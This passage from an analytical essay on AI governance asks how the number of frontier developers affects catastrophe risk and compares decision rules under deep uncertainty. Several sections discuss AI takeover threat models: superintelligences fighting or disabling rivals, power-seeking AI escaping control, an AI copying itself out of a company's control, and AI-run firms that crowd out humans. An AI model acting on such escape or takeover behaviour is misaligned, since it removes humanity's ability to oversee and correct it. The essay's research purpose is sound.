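Keeley's reasoning applies fairly well to AI. A developer with a profitable business has something to lose from a scandal or an accident, and less to lose if new rivals have taken most of its profits. Like the owners of an insured bank, its shareholders would bear only a small part of the cost of a large disaster. Profits can also pay for safety research, much as a bank's interest income covers its losses. However, in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, extra resources make the race safer only if there are few firms.

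Boyd and De Nicolò's effect has no obvious counterpart in AI, because AI developers don't lend money to customers who then choose how much risk to take. This removes the main reason to expect a second competitor to improve safety. Banking also has nothing like a race to build the first superintelligence. A bank doesn't win the whole market by moving a month before its rival, so bank data can't show how developers respond to a prize for coming first.

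Most of this banking research compares markets that already have several banks, or measures competition by profit margins rather than by the number of banks. It therefore provides little evidence about the effect of going from one AI developer to two, or from three to four.

Regulators also inspect banks and set minimum levels of capital, insurers repay depositors, and central banks lend in emergencies. These protections can encourage recklessness, but they limit the damage when a bank fails. AI developers face much lighter supervision, and no institution could compensate the world for a lasting loss of control over AI.

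Economists can measure the effect of competition on banks because many banks have failed. Almost 500 failed in the United States between 2008 and 2013, and regulators then changed the rules. A catastrophe, as the term is used for AI, would happen at most once, so nobody could estimate its probability by counting past cases.

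## How the number of developers affects who shapes the future

If the world develops advanced AI without a catastrophe, someone still has to decide what to do with it. One developer, or the government that controls it, might end up with most of the world's power, or several developers or governments might share that power. Lasting power could instead go to superintelligences (AIs far more capable than any human) that pursue their own goals.

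### One superintelligence or many

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each new superintelligence has a 10% chance of being aligned, which here means sharing humanity's values. If one superintelligence defeats all the others, it has a 10% chance of being aligned, whereas if many survive, roughly 10% of them will be. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer the world with many survivors, because humanity would almost certainly have some powerful advocates.

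If the value of the future rose in proportion to the share of AIs that are aligned, the averaging rule would apply, and a world with many superintelligences would be more predictable but no better on average. The case for such a world therefore depends on a minority of aligned AIs doing more than its proportional share of good. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think that a critical mass of aligned AIs might be enough to protect people, and that humans could keep some influence by joining coalitions, as small countries do.

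The chance of reaching the critical mass depends on how large it has to be. The table shows this chance for different numbers of superintelligences, each with an independent 10% chance of being aligned.

| Share that must be aligned | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 5% | 10% | 27% | 41% | 65% | 98% |
| At least 20% | 10% | 27% | 41% | 26% | 0.2% |
| More than 50% | 10% | 3% | 0.9% | 0.01% | almost 0 |

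If 5% is enough, a large population makes the future better on average and more certain. If humanity needs a majority, a single all-or-nothing draw gives it the best chance. If one unaligned superintelligence can kill everyone, aligned ones help only if they can stop it.

The draws also have to be independent, but developers probably tend to fail together. Even if they don't, three developers that each run a million copies of one model make only three draws, because each model's copies share the same values.

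Suppose there is a 50% chance that a common flaw leaves every superintelligence unaligned, and that otherwise each has a 20% chance of being aligned. Each then has a 10% chance overall. With a hundred superintelligences, the chance that at least 5% are aligned is 50%, compared with 98% if each independently had a 10% chance. But the chance that at least 20% are aligned is 27%, compared with 0.2%. So correlated failure is bad for humanity if humanity needs only a few aligned superintelligences to advocate for it, and good if it needs many.

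Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that humanity could become a casualty of a long war between superintelligences. Humanity would take the risk of creating a single superintelligence only once, but the risk of war among many may recur every year. Even if a world with a hundred superintelligences starts with a 98% chance of survival, a 1% annual risk of a war that kills everyone would bring that chance below 10% in about 230 years. The argument for many superintelligences therefore holds only if wars are very rare or become rarer over time.

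### When the first superintelligence can defeat the rest

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also model whether one superintelligence or several would survive. In the simplest version, the first AI to become powerful enough prepares an attack that would permanently disable its rival, and the rival prepares a defence. The outcome depends on three lengths of time: how long the attack takes to prepare, how long the defence takes, and how far the second AI lags behind the first. The first AI wins if

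attack time < lag + defence time.

This rule favours the attacker. A defender that works as fast as the attacker still loses if it starts later. The time an AI needs to become powerful enough doesn't affect the comparison, because it is the same for both AIs in the model.

Nobody knows these times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat them as normally distributed and work through two cases. The table gives each mean with its standard deviation in brackets, and the unit could be days.

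| | Lag | Attack time | Defence time | Lag + defence − attack | Chance that one AI dominates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long lag, fast attack | 60 (3) | 6 (1) | 3 (1) | 57 (3.3) | almost 100% |
| Short lag, slow attack | 15 (3) | 30 (3) | 3 (1) | −12 (4.4) | 0.3% |

In the second case, the mean margin is 15 + 3 − 30 = −12. The variances add, so the standard deviation is the square root of 9 + 1 + 9, or about 4.4. The first AI dominates only if the margin is positive, which means it must be more than 2.75 standard deviations above its mean. The probability of this is about 0.3%.

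More developers tend to shorten the lag between the leader and the next developer, because they fill the gaps between one level of capability and the next. Suppose each developer finishes its AI at a random time within the same year. If an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes three, the leader must be more than 27 days ahead. The chance of that is (1 − 27/365)^N, which is 86% with two developers, 79% with three, 68% with five and 46% with ten. If an attack takes only six days, the leader must be just over three days ahead, and the chance of that is 92% even with ten developers. So the number of developers matters much less if attacks are quick.

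Extra rivals can also deter an attack. In a fuller version of the model, an AI attacks only if it expects to gain. Suppose it values total victory at 1, leaving its rivals alone at 0.5 and a failed attack at 0. It will attack only if it has a better than even chance of defeating everyone. If it has an independent 80% chance against each rival, it will attack when it has one rival but not when it has four, because its chance of defeating all four is 41%. An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead has even more reason to defend itself.

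The model assumes that AIs don't bargain, since each could lie about its strength or break its promises. This assumption is hard to reconcile with the hope that humans could protect themselves by joining coalitions, which also depend on promises. If AIs can make reliable deals, several are more likely to survive, and humans have a better chance of being included.

Even so, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein do not conclude that the world should have more developers. More developers would make it harder for people to agree never to build power-seeking AI, and harder to detect and disable a dangerous AI before it escaped. Adding developers could therefore make a multipolar future more likely and the whole process more dangerous.

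### From developers to lasting powers

The simple model leaves out the possibility that a lead grows. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein discuss an example by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which an AI takes nine months to get from human level to a point where progress speeds up, then three more to become a strong superintelligence. A developer that starts six months ahead finishes three months before its rival reaches the faster stage. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill also expects that a small lead could become decisive.

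Whether this happens depends on how fast AI improves itself and how far rivals lag behind the leader. If capability doubles every month, a three-month lead makes the leader eight times as capable as its rival. If it doubles every six months, the same lead makes the leader only about 1.4 times as capable. The slower rate may be more realistic as long as training a new model takes months and building data centres takes longer.

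A coalition of rivals can also threaten a leader with a small advantage. If power is proportional to capability, a leader 1.4 times as strong as each of its rivals is weaker than any two of them together, so they have good reason to combine before it grows further. This makes it more likely that several powers will last, as long as the rivals notice the threat in time and trust one another enough to act.

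Once several powers exist, they may last. MacAskill points out that if defence becomes much easier than attack, even a weak power can keep what it has indefinitely. In space, whoever reaches a distant star system first may be able to hold it. How power was divided when space was settled would then matter for as long as civilisation survives.

But the number of lasting powers may differ from the number of developers. The eight or so frontier developers of late 2026 could become two powers if the American and Chinese governments each took control of the companies in their own country. A single developer could give thousands of organisations a share of power by publishing its model's weights. The number of developers is therefore at best a rough guide to whether the future will be unipolar or multipolar.

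### Conflict between lasting powers

More powers mean more possible conflicts. Two powers make one pair, five make ten pairs and ten make 45. If each pair independently had a 1% chance of starting a war that destroyed civilisation, the total risk would be 1% with two powers, 10% with five and 36% with ten. In this example, each extra power makes the future worse on average. It also makes the future less certain, because the risk rises towards 50%.

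Real conflicts aren't independent, and powers that could attack one another may also deter one another. Seeking a unipolar future doesn't avoid the risk of war either, because one power would have to emerge from a world of many armed states. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an online essay, warns that if rivals believed one project was about to take over the world, they might attack it first. The danger of war could therefore be greatest while the number of powers is falling to one.

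### Competition that wears away human control

Humanity could also lose control without any AI attacking it. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagines companies buying software that makes managers' decisions. Companies that refuse fall behind, so nearly every company adopts it. The most automated companies trade mainly with one another, because humans are too slow. In time, these companies can mine, build and manufacture without human help.

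Goods are cheap and plentiful, so regulators struggle to show that anyone has suffered harm. By the time people realise that the companies' goals don't include human survival, they depend on the companies too heavily to shut them down. The companies then gradually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that humans need.

Critch tells several versions of the story. In one, managers lose their jobs first, in another, engineers do, and in a third, banks automate to keep up. All end the same way because competition favours whoever automates fastest. If Critch is right, competition makes outcomes worse and narrows their spread, since many paths lead to the same bad future. Making one company's AI safe might not help, because a less careful competitor could take its place.

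Jan Kulveit and colleagues extend the concern to culture and government in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Institutions serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over those roles, governments and companies will have less reason to listen to people, even if elections and markets continue. Kulveit and colleagues also cite AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks's argument that evolutionary pressures will tend to favour selfish AIs.

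Spending even a small part of its income on helping people can greatly reduce a group's share of resources over time. Suppose two groups of AIs start with equal resources. One spends 5% of its income on helping people and grows by 19% a year, while the other spends nothing on people and grows by 20%. The helpful group's share of resources falls from 50% to 30% after 100 years and to 8% after 300. Its resources still grow enormously, so people could become richer even as their share shrinks. But people are in danger if the other group can take the resources they need to live.

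One objection to Critch's story is that an aligned company could automate as fully as its competitors, trade as quickly and still pay its profits to human owners. Competition would then do little harm. The objection seems right if serving people puts a company at almost no disadvantage until the profits are spent, but less so if the company has to slow down for humans to understand and approve its decisions.

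Another doubt is whether AI would keep advancing without interruption while humans lose influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual scenarios tend to assume this. If weakened institutions could no longer support building chips and power stations, the process might stall, or end in a collapse that hurt AI systems as well as people.

It is also unclear how much the number of developers matters here. A lone developer could set off the whole process by selling the same AI to thousands of competing companies. Having one developer would help only if that developer, or a government, used that position to restrain competition among the developer's customers.

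The economist Henry Thompson thinks competition between superintelligences could protect people. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), he considers AIs that care nothing for human welfare but want what humans produce. If people can move from one AI's territory to another's, an AI that takes too much will lose the people who produce for it, so competition limits how much each AI takes.

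People fare worse if there is only one superintelligence and they cannot leave, but a patient AI still has reason to spare them. Suppose humans produce 100 units a year. The AI can take all 100 now and get nothing afterwards, or take 60 every year and leave enough for people to keep working. If it values next year's income at a fraction d of this year's, taking 60 a year is worth 60/(1 − d), which is more than 100 whenever d is above 0.4.

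Thompson therefore predicts that having several powers shifts outcomes for the better, while Critch predicts the opposite. They disagree about whether humans will still have something to offer. Thompson's argument works if an AI gains more from what humans produce than from using the same land and energy itself, but in Critch's story the machines no longer need humans.

### One group in charge

People who worry about a lone developer are often worried about its human leaders. A would-be dictator has always needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom might refuse to cooperate. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, AI could remove this dependence by giving a small group a huge AI workforce. The danger grows if one developer's AI speeds up its own development and leaves everyone else far behind.

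In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill describes how such a group could make its rule permanent. It would write a constitution, train an AI to enforce it and give that AI control of the police and the army. It would store copies in several places in case somebody destroyed one. As the AI learned and changed, the rulers could restart the original version to check that its successors still followed the constitution. They could also design future citizens, human or digital, to support the system.

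The group wouldn't need all these powers at the start. A government that could secure its position for 10 years might use that time to develop the means to secure it for 20 more, and then for another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

MacAskill expects a dictatorship to be worse than average, because people who seize power are more likely to be cruel or narcissistic and because nobody could force them to defend their moral views. So concentrating power would make outcomes worse on average. It would also widen their spread, since the whole future would depend on one group's values.

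This is compatible with MacAskill's definition of lock-in as an event that greatly reduces uncertainty about how the future will turn out, because that uncertainty can be large until the lock-in happens. MacAskill expects the variance in the future's value to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. Suppose a single ruler is equally likely to create a future that scores 0.1 or 0.9. The variance is 0.16 before anyone knows which, and zero once the ruler has fixed the outcome. The earlier variance is the relevant one for people who must decide today whether to risk having such a ruler. If ten independent rulers shared power and the outcome were the average of their results, the variance beforehand would be only 0.016.

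### Sharing the future

Several powers with different values might reach a better outcome than an average of those values. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse imagine one group that wants a pleasant future of a familiar kind and another that wants to create as much happiness as possible. If the first group had the Milky Way and the second had all the other galaxies within reach, both would get nearly everything they wanted.

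Suppose each of two groups scores the future at 1 if it gets everything and 0 if the other group does. If one group takes all the power and each is equally likely to win, each group's score has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25. An equal split with no trade might guarantee both groups 0.5, which removes the spread without changing the mean. A good trade might give both 0.9. Trade can therefore raise the mean as well as reduce the spread.

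The gains are smaller if both groups want as many resources as possible for incompatible purposes. One group might also bargain by threatening to do something the other finds terrible. If a tenth of all resources went into carrying out such threats after the good deal, and each unit of harm counted as much as five units of good, the score would fall from 0.9 to 0.31. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that even a small risk that threats are carried out could destroy much of the value of a future with many groups. A multipolar future can therefore be better or much worse than a unipolar one, depending on whether its institutions prevent extortion.

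They also argue that concentrated power makes a good compromise less likely, because the people in power may not include anyone who holds the best moral views. Suppose 1% of people hold a certain view. If one person chosen at random has all the power, there is a 1% chance that they hold it. If ten randomly chosen people share power, the chance that at least one of them holds it is about 10%, and with a thousand people it is almost 100%. Going from one developer to ten therefore does little for minority views if each developer has a single ruler. Spreading power among many people inside or outside the developers would do far more.

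### A single Western project

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson weigh several of these dangers in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), and ask what would change if one project, probably American, replaced several. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do almost any intellectual task as well as people can.

A single project would end the race between Western companies. Hadshar and Davidson think this benefit may be modest, because regulation could also ease the race and because competition sometimes encourages companies to publish safety research or look for faults in one another's systems. *ai centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay against centralisation, concedes that decentralised development may make high safety standards harder to coordinate.

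Pooling the West's computing power in a single project might lengthen the American lead over China and allow more time for caution. But China might respond by pooling its own resources, and a large American project could be slow and bureaucratic, so the overall effect is uncertain. The effect on security is uncertain too. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and more money to protect them, but it would also be a more tempting target.

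Hadshar and Davidson are more confident that a single project would concentrate power. It would have no Western competitors with the expertise to expose wrongdoing, and it would have less reason to sell its best AI to the public. It would probably work more closely with the US government than any one of several companies would. Rules could require the project to share its AI and accept oversight, but it might ignore them once it became powerful enough.

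Their best guess is that centralisation is "probably net bad" because of this concentration of power, though they stress that they are very uncertain. This judgement concerns a shift in outcomes more than their spread. They also think the gap between good and bad versions of either arrangement is larger than the gap between having one project and several.

Whether a single AI project would be better than several depends largely on how likely AI is to escape human control. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. Suppose a single project would cut the risk of an AI takeover by a quarter but raise the risk of a permanent dictatorship from 5% to 15%, and that a dictatorship would be half as bad as a takeover. The extra risk of dictatorship would then be as bad as five percentage points of takeover risk. If the takeover risk started at 8%, a single project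 would remove only two points and do more harm than good, but at 40% it would remove ten points and be worthwhile.

The choice also depends on how good the future would be without a catastrophe. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) puts the chance of avoiding catastrophe this century above 80%, but expects the surviving futures to be less than 10% as good as the best feasible one. If the chance is exactly 80%, surviving futures score 0.1, the best feasible future scores 1 and a catastrophe scores 0, the mean score is 0.08. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise the mean to 0.10, and so would improving surviving futures from 0.1 to 0.125. But if surviving futures scored 0.9, raising them to 1 would add only 0.08 to the mean, while removing the risk of catastrophe would add 0.18.

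## Choosing when the models disagree

A government deciding how many frontier developers to allow would get conflicting advice, because researchers disagree about whether adding a developer raises or lowers risk, and by how much. In Gan's main scenario, a third developer makes catastrophe more likely. In Polborn's model, a third developer usually makes it less likely. Hadshar and Davidson worry more about having only one project.

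Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, call this situation deep uncertainty. Analysts don't know, or the people involved cannot agree on, which model is right, what probabilities to put into it, or how to value the outcomes. All three problems arise here. Researchers disagree about whether one developer's failure would ruin everything. The probabilities are also unsettled, and Gan runs the same model with a 25% and a 75% chance of catastrophe. People also disagree about how bad a permanent dictatorship would be compared with extinction.

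*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes degrees of uncertainty. When uncertainty is mild, statistics are a good guide. When it is greater, people can list the possible outcomes but not their probabilities. When it is more severe, they know that they don't understand how the parts of the system fit together, and when it is most severe, they don't know what they are missing. The effect of the number of AI developers seems to belong in the middle of this scale, because researchers can list the main mechanisms but nobody has tested a model that combines them.

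### Three models and three choices

The next table uses invented figures to show how people might choose under deep uncertainty. It gives the chance of catastrophe under each model with one, three or eight developers. In the race model, each additional developer adds pressure to hurry. In the two-is-worst model, the danger peaks with two developers and then falls. In the single-project model, the main danger is that a lone developer takes permanent control, which counts as a catastrophe here.

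| Chance of catastrophe (invented) | 1 developer | 3 developers | 8 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race model | 10% | 30% | 45% |
| Two-is-worst model | 10% | 28% | 18% |
| Single-project model | 40% | 20% | 15% |
| Average of the three | 20% | 26% | 26% |
| Worst of the three | 40% | 30% | 45% |
| Largest regret, in percentage points | 25 | 20 | 35 |

Someone who thinks the three models are equally likely should compare the averages and choose one developer. Someone who wants protection against the worst case should choose three, because the risk is then at most 30%.

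The regret of a choice is how much worse it turns out than the best choice would have been. If the single-project model is right, the best choice is eight developers, with a risk of 15%. Choosing one developer would carry a risk of 40%, so its regret would be 25 points. Choosing three has a regret of 20 points under the race model, 18 under the two-is-worst model and 5 under the single-project model. Its largest regret is therefore 20 points, which is lower than the largest regret of either other choice.

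The rules give different answers because one developer is the best choice under two models and by far the worst under the third. Under averaging, the two good results offset the bad one, but under the other two rules they do not. Having three developers is not the best choice under any model, but it is never more than 20 points from the best.

### How disagreement adds to the spread

Doubt about which model is right adds to the variance, as it did with Gan's figures of 25% and 75%. The law of total variance gives the general rule:

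total variance = average variance within the models + variance of the models' means.

With only two outcomes, the variance within a model is p(1 − p), as before. Giving the three models equal weight produces these figures:

| | 1 developer | 3 developers | 8 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average variance within the models | 0.1400 | 0.1905 | 0.1742 |
| Variance of the models' means | 0.0200 | 0.0019 | 0.0182 |
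| Total variance | 0.1600 | 0.1924 | 0.1924 |

Average risk and total variance are the same with three developers as with eight. But disagreement between the models accounts for 9% of the variance with eight developers and only 1% with three. Finding out which model is right would tell us much more about a world with eight developers than about a world with three. In every column, most of the variance would remain even if everyone knew the right model.

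### How the answer depends on the models people admit

Leaving out a single model can change the answer completely.

| Models considered | Lowest average | Lowest worst case | Lowest largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Without the race model | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Without the two-is-worst model | 1 or 3 (tie) | 3 | 3 |
| Without the single-project model | 1 | 1 | 1 |

So someone who dismisses the danger of a lone developer should prefer one developer under every rule, while someone who dismisses the danger of races should prefer eight. The choice of which models to include in the table may matter more than the choice of rule.

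Equal weights also depend on how people count models. If somebody publishes a second single-project model with the same figures as the first, the averages become 25% for one developer, 24.5% for three and 23.25% for eight. The choice then changes from one developer to eight, although nobody has learned anything about the world. The worst cases and the regrets don't change.

Those two rules have a different weakness. Someone who wanted to prevent a world with three developers could propose a model in which that world has a 50% chance of catastrophe. The worst-case rule would then favour one developer, however implausible the new model was. Lempert and colleagues mention this problem when discussing the statistician Leonard Savage's proposal to minimise the largest regret. The rule can be too sensitive to unlikely disasters, it ignores how many people hold a view, and people can manipulate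 it by misstating their beliefs.

Adding an option that nobody would choose can change which of the other options has the smallest largest regret. Suppose the new option is a secret state project with a 3% risk under the race model and a 50% risk under the other two. Its largest regret is 40 points, so it isn't chosen. But it lowers the best possible risk under the race model from 10% to 3%, which raises the largest regret for the three-developer option from 20 points to 27. The largest regret for the one-developer option is still 25 points, so that option becomes the preferred choice.

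Another approach is to try every possible way of dividing the weight among the three models. Having one developer gives the lowest average risk for 67% of these divisions, having eight does for 28%, and having three does for 5%. Under the "domain criterion", proposed by Martin Starr in 1966, having one developer would therefore be the best choice.

People could instead ask how often each choice keeps the risk within an acceptable limit. If the limit is 30%, three developers meet it for every division of the weight, one developer for 89% of divisions and eight for 72%. If the limit is 25%, one developer meets it for 75%, eight for 51% and three for 31%. A small change in the limit can therefore change the ranking.

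Mogensen and Thorstad liken the two approaches to voting systems. Starr's criterion resembles an election in which each voter names one favourite, so similar candidates can split the vote. Adding an option of nine developers, with nearly the same risks as eight, could take away much of the support for eight. Asking what is good enough resembles approval voting, where voters can support both options.

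They also wonder whether counting divisions of the weight implicitly assigns probabilities to the models. In this example it does. If every division counts equally, each model's average weight is one-third, which is the assumption people were trying to avoid.

### Robust decision making

Lempert and colleagues developed a method called robust decision making at RAND, an American research organisation. Analysts look for a policy that does reasonably well in a wide range of futures, instead of predicting the future and choosing the best response. They still have to choose which models to consider, but they are less likely to leave one out by accident.

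They start by listing the available policies, the uncertainties outside the decision-maker's control, the measures of success, and the possible relationships among them. For the number of AI developers, the policies might include licensing newcomers or merging existing projects. The uncertainties would include how strongly developers' failures are correlated and how much easier attack is than defence. The chance of catastrophe and the concentration of power could both be measures of success. The relationships would come from the race models and their alternatives.

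A computer then combines these ingredients into hundreds or even millions of scenarios. Each scenario is one guess about how the world works together with one policy. For every scenario, the computer calculates the regret:

regret = performance of the best policy in that future − performance of the chosen policy in the same future.

Analysts look for a policy with small regret in most futures, according to several measures of success. They then use a computer to search for futures in which the policy does badly, and people suggest surprises that the computer may have missed. The analysts use these failures to improve the policy and then repeat the search. Finally, they describe the futures in which the policy would still fail, so that decision-makers know what risks they are taking.

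Lempert and colleagues recommend including doubtful futures at the start. Analysts can examine a strange scenario if it turns out to matter and remove it if it is impossible, but they get no warning if they leave out a future that later happens.

They demonstrated the method on economic growth and the environment in the twenty-first century. No fixed policy did well in enough of the futures. The most promising policy set environmental targets for the next ten years and adjusted its measures annually, but relaxed the targets if the costs became too high. Robust policies often adapt in this way, because a policy that changes as people learn doesn't need to be right at the start.

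In a smaller study that Mogensen and Thorstad describe, David Robalino and Lempert compared three climate policies: a carbon tax, subsidies for cleaner technology, and both together. They searched 1,611 combinations of assumptions and identified the five assumptions that mattered most. The combined policy did better when people differed in their preferences and new technologies became much cheaper or better understood as more people used them. A similar result would be useful for AI because it would identify the beliefs that should lead someone to prefer one number of developers to another, rather than recommend a number.

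Mogensen and Thorstad point out that there is little direct evidence that the method leads to better long-run results, because it is only a few decades old and long-term policies take longer than that to show results. They also found no rule for deciding how small a regret has to be, and the choice of standard can reverse the answer.

### Its use on AI so far

RAND lists water, energy and coastal planning as areas where its researchers use robust decision making. For AI, there have been more proposals than analyses. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) treats AI regulation as a case of deep uncertainty and recommends that governments be able to act early and change their rules quickly. At a workshop on AI governance that RAND (2025) organised, participants tried a related method in which they imagined a future they wanted and worked out how the world could get there.

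*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a more detailed scheme, in which a public authority would keep a library of scenarios, such as an AI copying itself out of a company's control without becoming more capable. AI developers, cloud companies and government agencies would each register what they would do, what would trigger it and what resources they would commit. The authority could then look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Companies might also put up money they would lose if they failed to act.

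An advantage of this proposal is that companies can disclose how they would respond to a disaster without agreeing on how likely one is. Agreement on prevention may be much harder. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which people contributed far less when they didn't know where a dangerous threshold lay. Developers in Polborn's model don't know where the threshold lies either.

No published study seems to have applied the full method to the number of AI developers. That would require models that let researchers try the same policy under different assumptions. Existing race models are a start, but they mostly cover catastrophe and speed, and few include what happens to power after the race.

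### Whether a wider spread is bad in itself

Even people who agree on all the probabilities can disagree about whether a mean-preserving spread is bad. One reason to dislike uncertainty about money is that an extra £1,000 matters less to a rich person than to a poor one. That reason doesn't apply here because the scores already measure how good each future is, so anyone who dislikes spread in the scores must care about risk itself.

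In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) describes a birdwatcher who enjoys every new species equally. One nature reserve is certain to offer 49 new species, while another offers an even chance of 100 or none. The second offers one more species on average, but it seems reasonable to prefer the first.

The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility allows for this preference. Suppose three possible futures have scores u₁, u₂ and u₃, from worst to best. Their risk-weighted value is

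u₁ + r(chance of at least u₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(chance of u₃) × (u₃ − u₂).

The function r describes a person's attitude to risk. If r(x) = x, the formula gives the ordinary average. If r(x) = x², a 50% chance of an improvement counts for only 25%, so the person gives more weight to bad outcomes.

In the earlier example, a mean-preserving spread widened the scores from 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. With r(x) = x², that change lowers the risk-weighted value from 0.425 to 0.35.

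With equal weights, this kind of risk aversion would not change the choice in the invented table. There are only two outcomes, so the best option is the one with the lowest chance of catastrophe, whatever a person's attitude to risk. Someone who chooses three developers to avoid the worst case distrusts the weights, which is different from disliking risk.

Buchak also argues that people making decisions for future generations should be very cautious, since they cannot ask those generations how much risk they would accept. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, reports that Buchak's rough limit on reasonable caution is caring five times as much about the worse half of outcomes as about the better half. At that limit, an even chance of 0.3 or 0.7 would have a value of 0.37 instead of 0.5.

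### When caution counts against survival

Pettigrew shows that cautious people need not put preventing extinction first if some futures would be worse than extinction, such as a billion years in which a small elite enslaves everybody else. Such a future would score below 0 on the scale used so far.

Pettigrew's model has four possible futures, with values measured in years of extremely happy human life.

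| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Middling | 10¹¹ | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

Preventing extinction makes the other three futures more likely in proportion. That improves the average, because the long happy future is 100 times as likely as the long miserable one. But if r(x) = x^1.5, a moderate degree of risk aversion, the long happy future has a weight of about 3 in 100 million and the long miserable one about 15 in 100 million. Their values are equally far from zero, so the miserable future outweighs the happy one, and the theory favours making extinction more likely.

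Pettigrew doesn't endorse this conclusion and expects many readers to see it as a reason to reject one of the assumptions. The conclusion holds whatever the initial probability of extinction, but it reverses if r(x) = x^1.3. It also reverses if the long happy future is more than about 2.5 times as good as Pettigrew assumes, perhaps because art and knowledge have value of their own.

The argument affects the choice between few and many developers even for people who would never consider hastening extinction. Suppose, for illustration, that a single project has an 8% chance of causing extinction, which scores 0, and a 4% chance of creating a miserable dictatorship, which scores −1. Otherwise, the future scores 0.8. Several projects have a 17% chance of causing extinction and no chance of creating such a dictatorship, and otherwise the future again scores 0.8. Both options average 0.664. With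 r(x) = x², the single project is worth 0.541 and several projects are worth 0.551. A risk-averse person could therefore prefer several projects even though they more than double the chance of extinction.

### Replies to Pettigrew

In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) reply that someone who fears a long miserable future should try to prevent it directly, for example by making permanent dictatorship less likely. Moving probability from misery to a good future is better than moving it from misery to extinction, whatever a person's attitude to risk. The likely routes to extinction, such as a great war or a rush to build advanced AI, could also make a miserable future more likely.

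Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also question whether we should adopt other people's attitudes to risk. Pettigrew describes the leader of a group of climbers roped together, who must choose between a dangerous ascent and a safe descent. Most people think the leader should descend if some of the others are cautious. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think a simpler explanation for this judgment is that the leader shouldn't expose people to serious harm without their consent.

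Decisions that affect who will exist create another difficulty. In one of their examples, a couple could have a child now or a different child later. The earlier child would have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life and would grow up to dislike risk. The later child would have a satisfactory life and would grow up to enjoy risk. If the couple judge their choice by the risk attitude of the child they have, they will always conclude that they should have made the other choice. The number of AI developers could also affect which people, and perhaps which digital minds, come to exist.

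Mogensen thinks respecting people's attitudes to risk means working out how good a gamble is for each person and then combining the results. We can't work that out for people who would exist in only some of the outcomes, because they have no level of welfare in the others. Nearly everyone in the far future is in that position, so respect for their attitudes may give us no guidance.

These replies mainly challenge the duty to be cautious on behalf of future people. They don't show that it is irrational for a person to dislike spread. The practical reply is stronger, because it applies whether or not Buchak's theory is correct.

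### Cluelessness about the long run

The philosopher Hilary Greaves raises a more basic doubt in *Cluelessness* (2016). Almost anything a person does could have enormous effects in the distant future. Helping a stranger across the road might change whom that stranger later meets, and so which children are born. But there is no reason to expect such effects to be good rather than bad, so people can reasonably ignore them.

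Other decisions are harder because we have specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions, and no clear way to weigh them against each other. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness. Choosing the number of AI developers looks like a clear example. An extra developer might discover a safety method, start a reckless race or prevent a dictatorship, and each possibility could outweigh the others.

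One response is to consider every set of probabilities that fits the evidence, rather than just one, and to rule out a choice only if another choice is better under all of them. If any division of weight between the two models were reasonable, this test would not eliminate one, three or eight developers in the invented table. Three developers, for example, have the lowest average risk if the race model gets 40% of the weight and the single-project model gets 60%.

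Mogensen and Thorstad worry that such a rule gives extreme opinions too much influence, since one unusual set of probabilities can prevent a choice from being ruled out. But even if we are clueless about the number of developers, we can still judge some other choices. For instance, a reliable safety method that lowers every developer's chance of failure reduces the risk under all the simple combination rules.

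### Keeping options open

We may learn more later, which is a reason to avoid decisions that are hard to reverse. Adding developers may be one. A government can force companies to merge, but it cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded or make researchers forget what they know.

Suppose people will learn which model in the invented table is right before any catastrophe happens, and that they can then add developers but not remove them. The average risks change as follows:

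| Number of developers at the start | If the number can never change | If it can rise after people learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 11.7% |
| 3 | 26% | 21% |
| 8 | 26% | 26% |

Starting with one developer now has a much larger advantage, because it leaves people a choice to make later, while starting with eight does not. They would keep one developer if the race model or the two-is-worst model is right, with a risk of 10%, and move to eight if the single-project model is right, with a risk of 15%.

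Mogensen and Thorstad explain that the operations researcher Jonathan Rosenhead and his colleagues proposed measuring this flexibility by counting the acceptable long-run plans that remain possible after the first decision. In the invented table, the best final number is either one or eight, depending on the model. Starting with one developer keeps both possible, while starting with three or eight keeps only one of them.

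The calculation assumes that a lone developer will allow competitors to enter later, which people who fear a lone developer doubt. Suppose the single-project model includes a 60% chance that the developer makes its position permanent before anyone can respond. The risk under that model is then 30%, and starting with one developer no longer has a better worst case than starting with three. Having few developers preserves options only if someone else can still change the arrangement.

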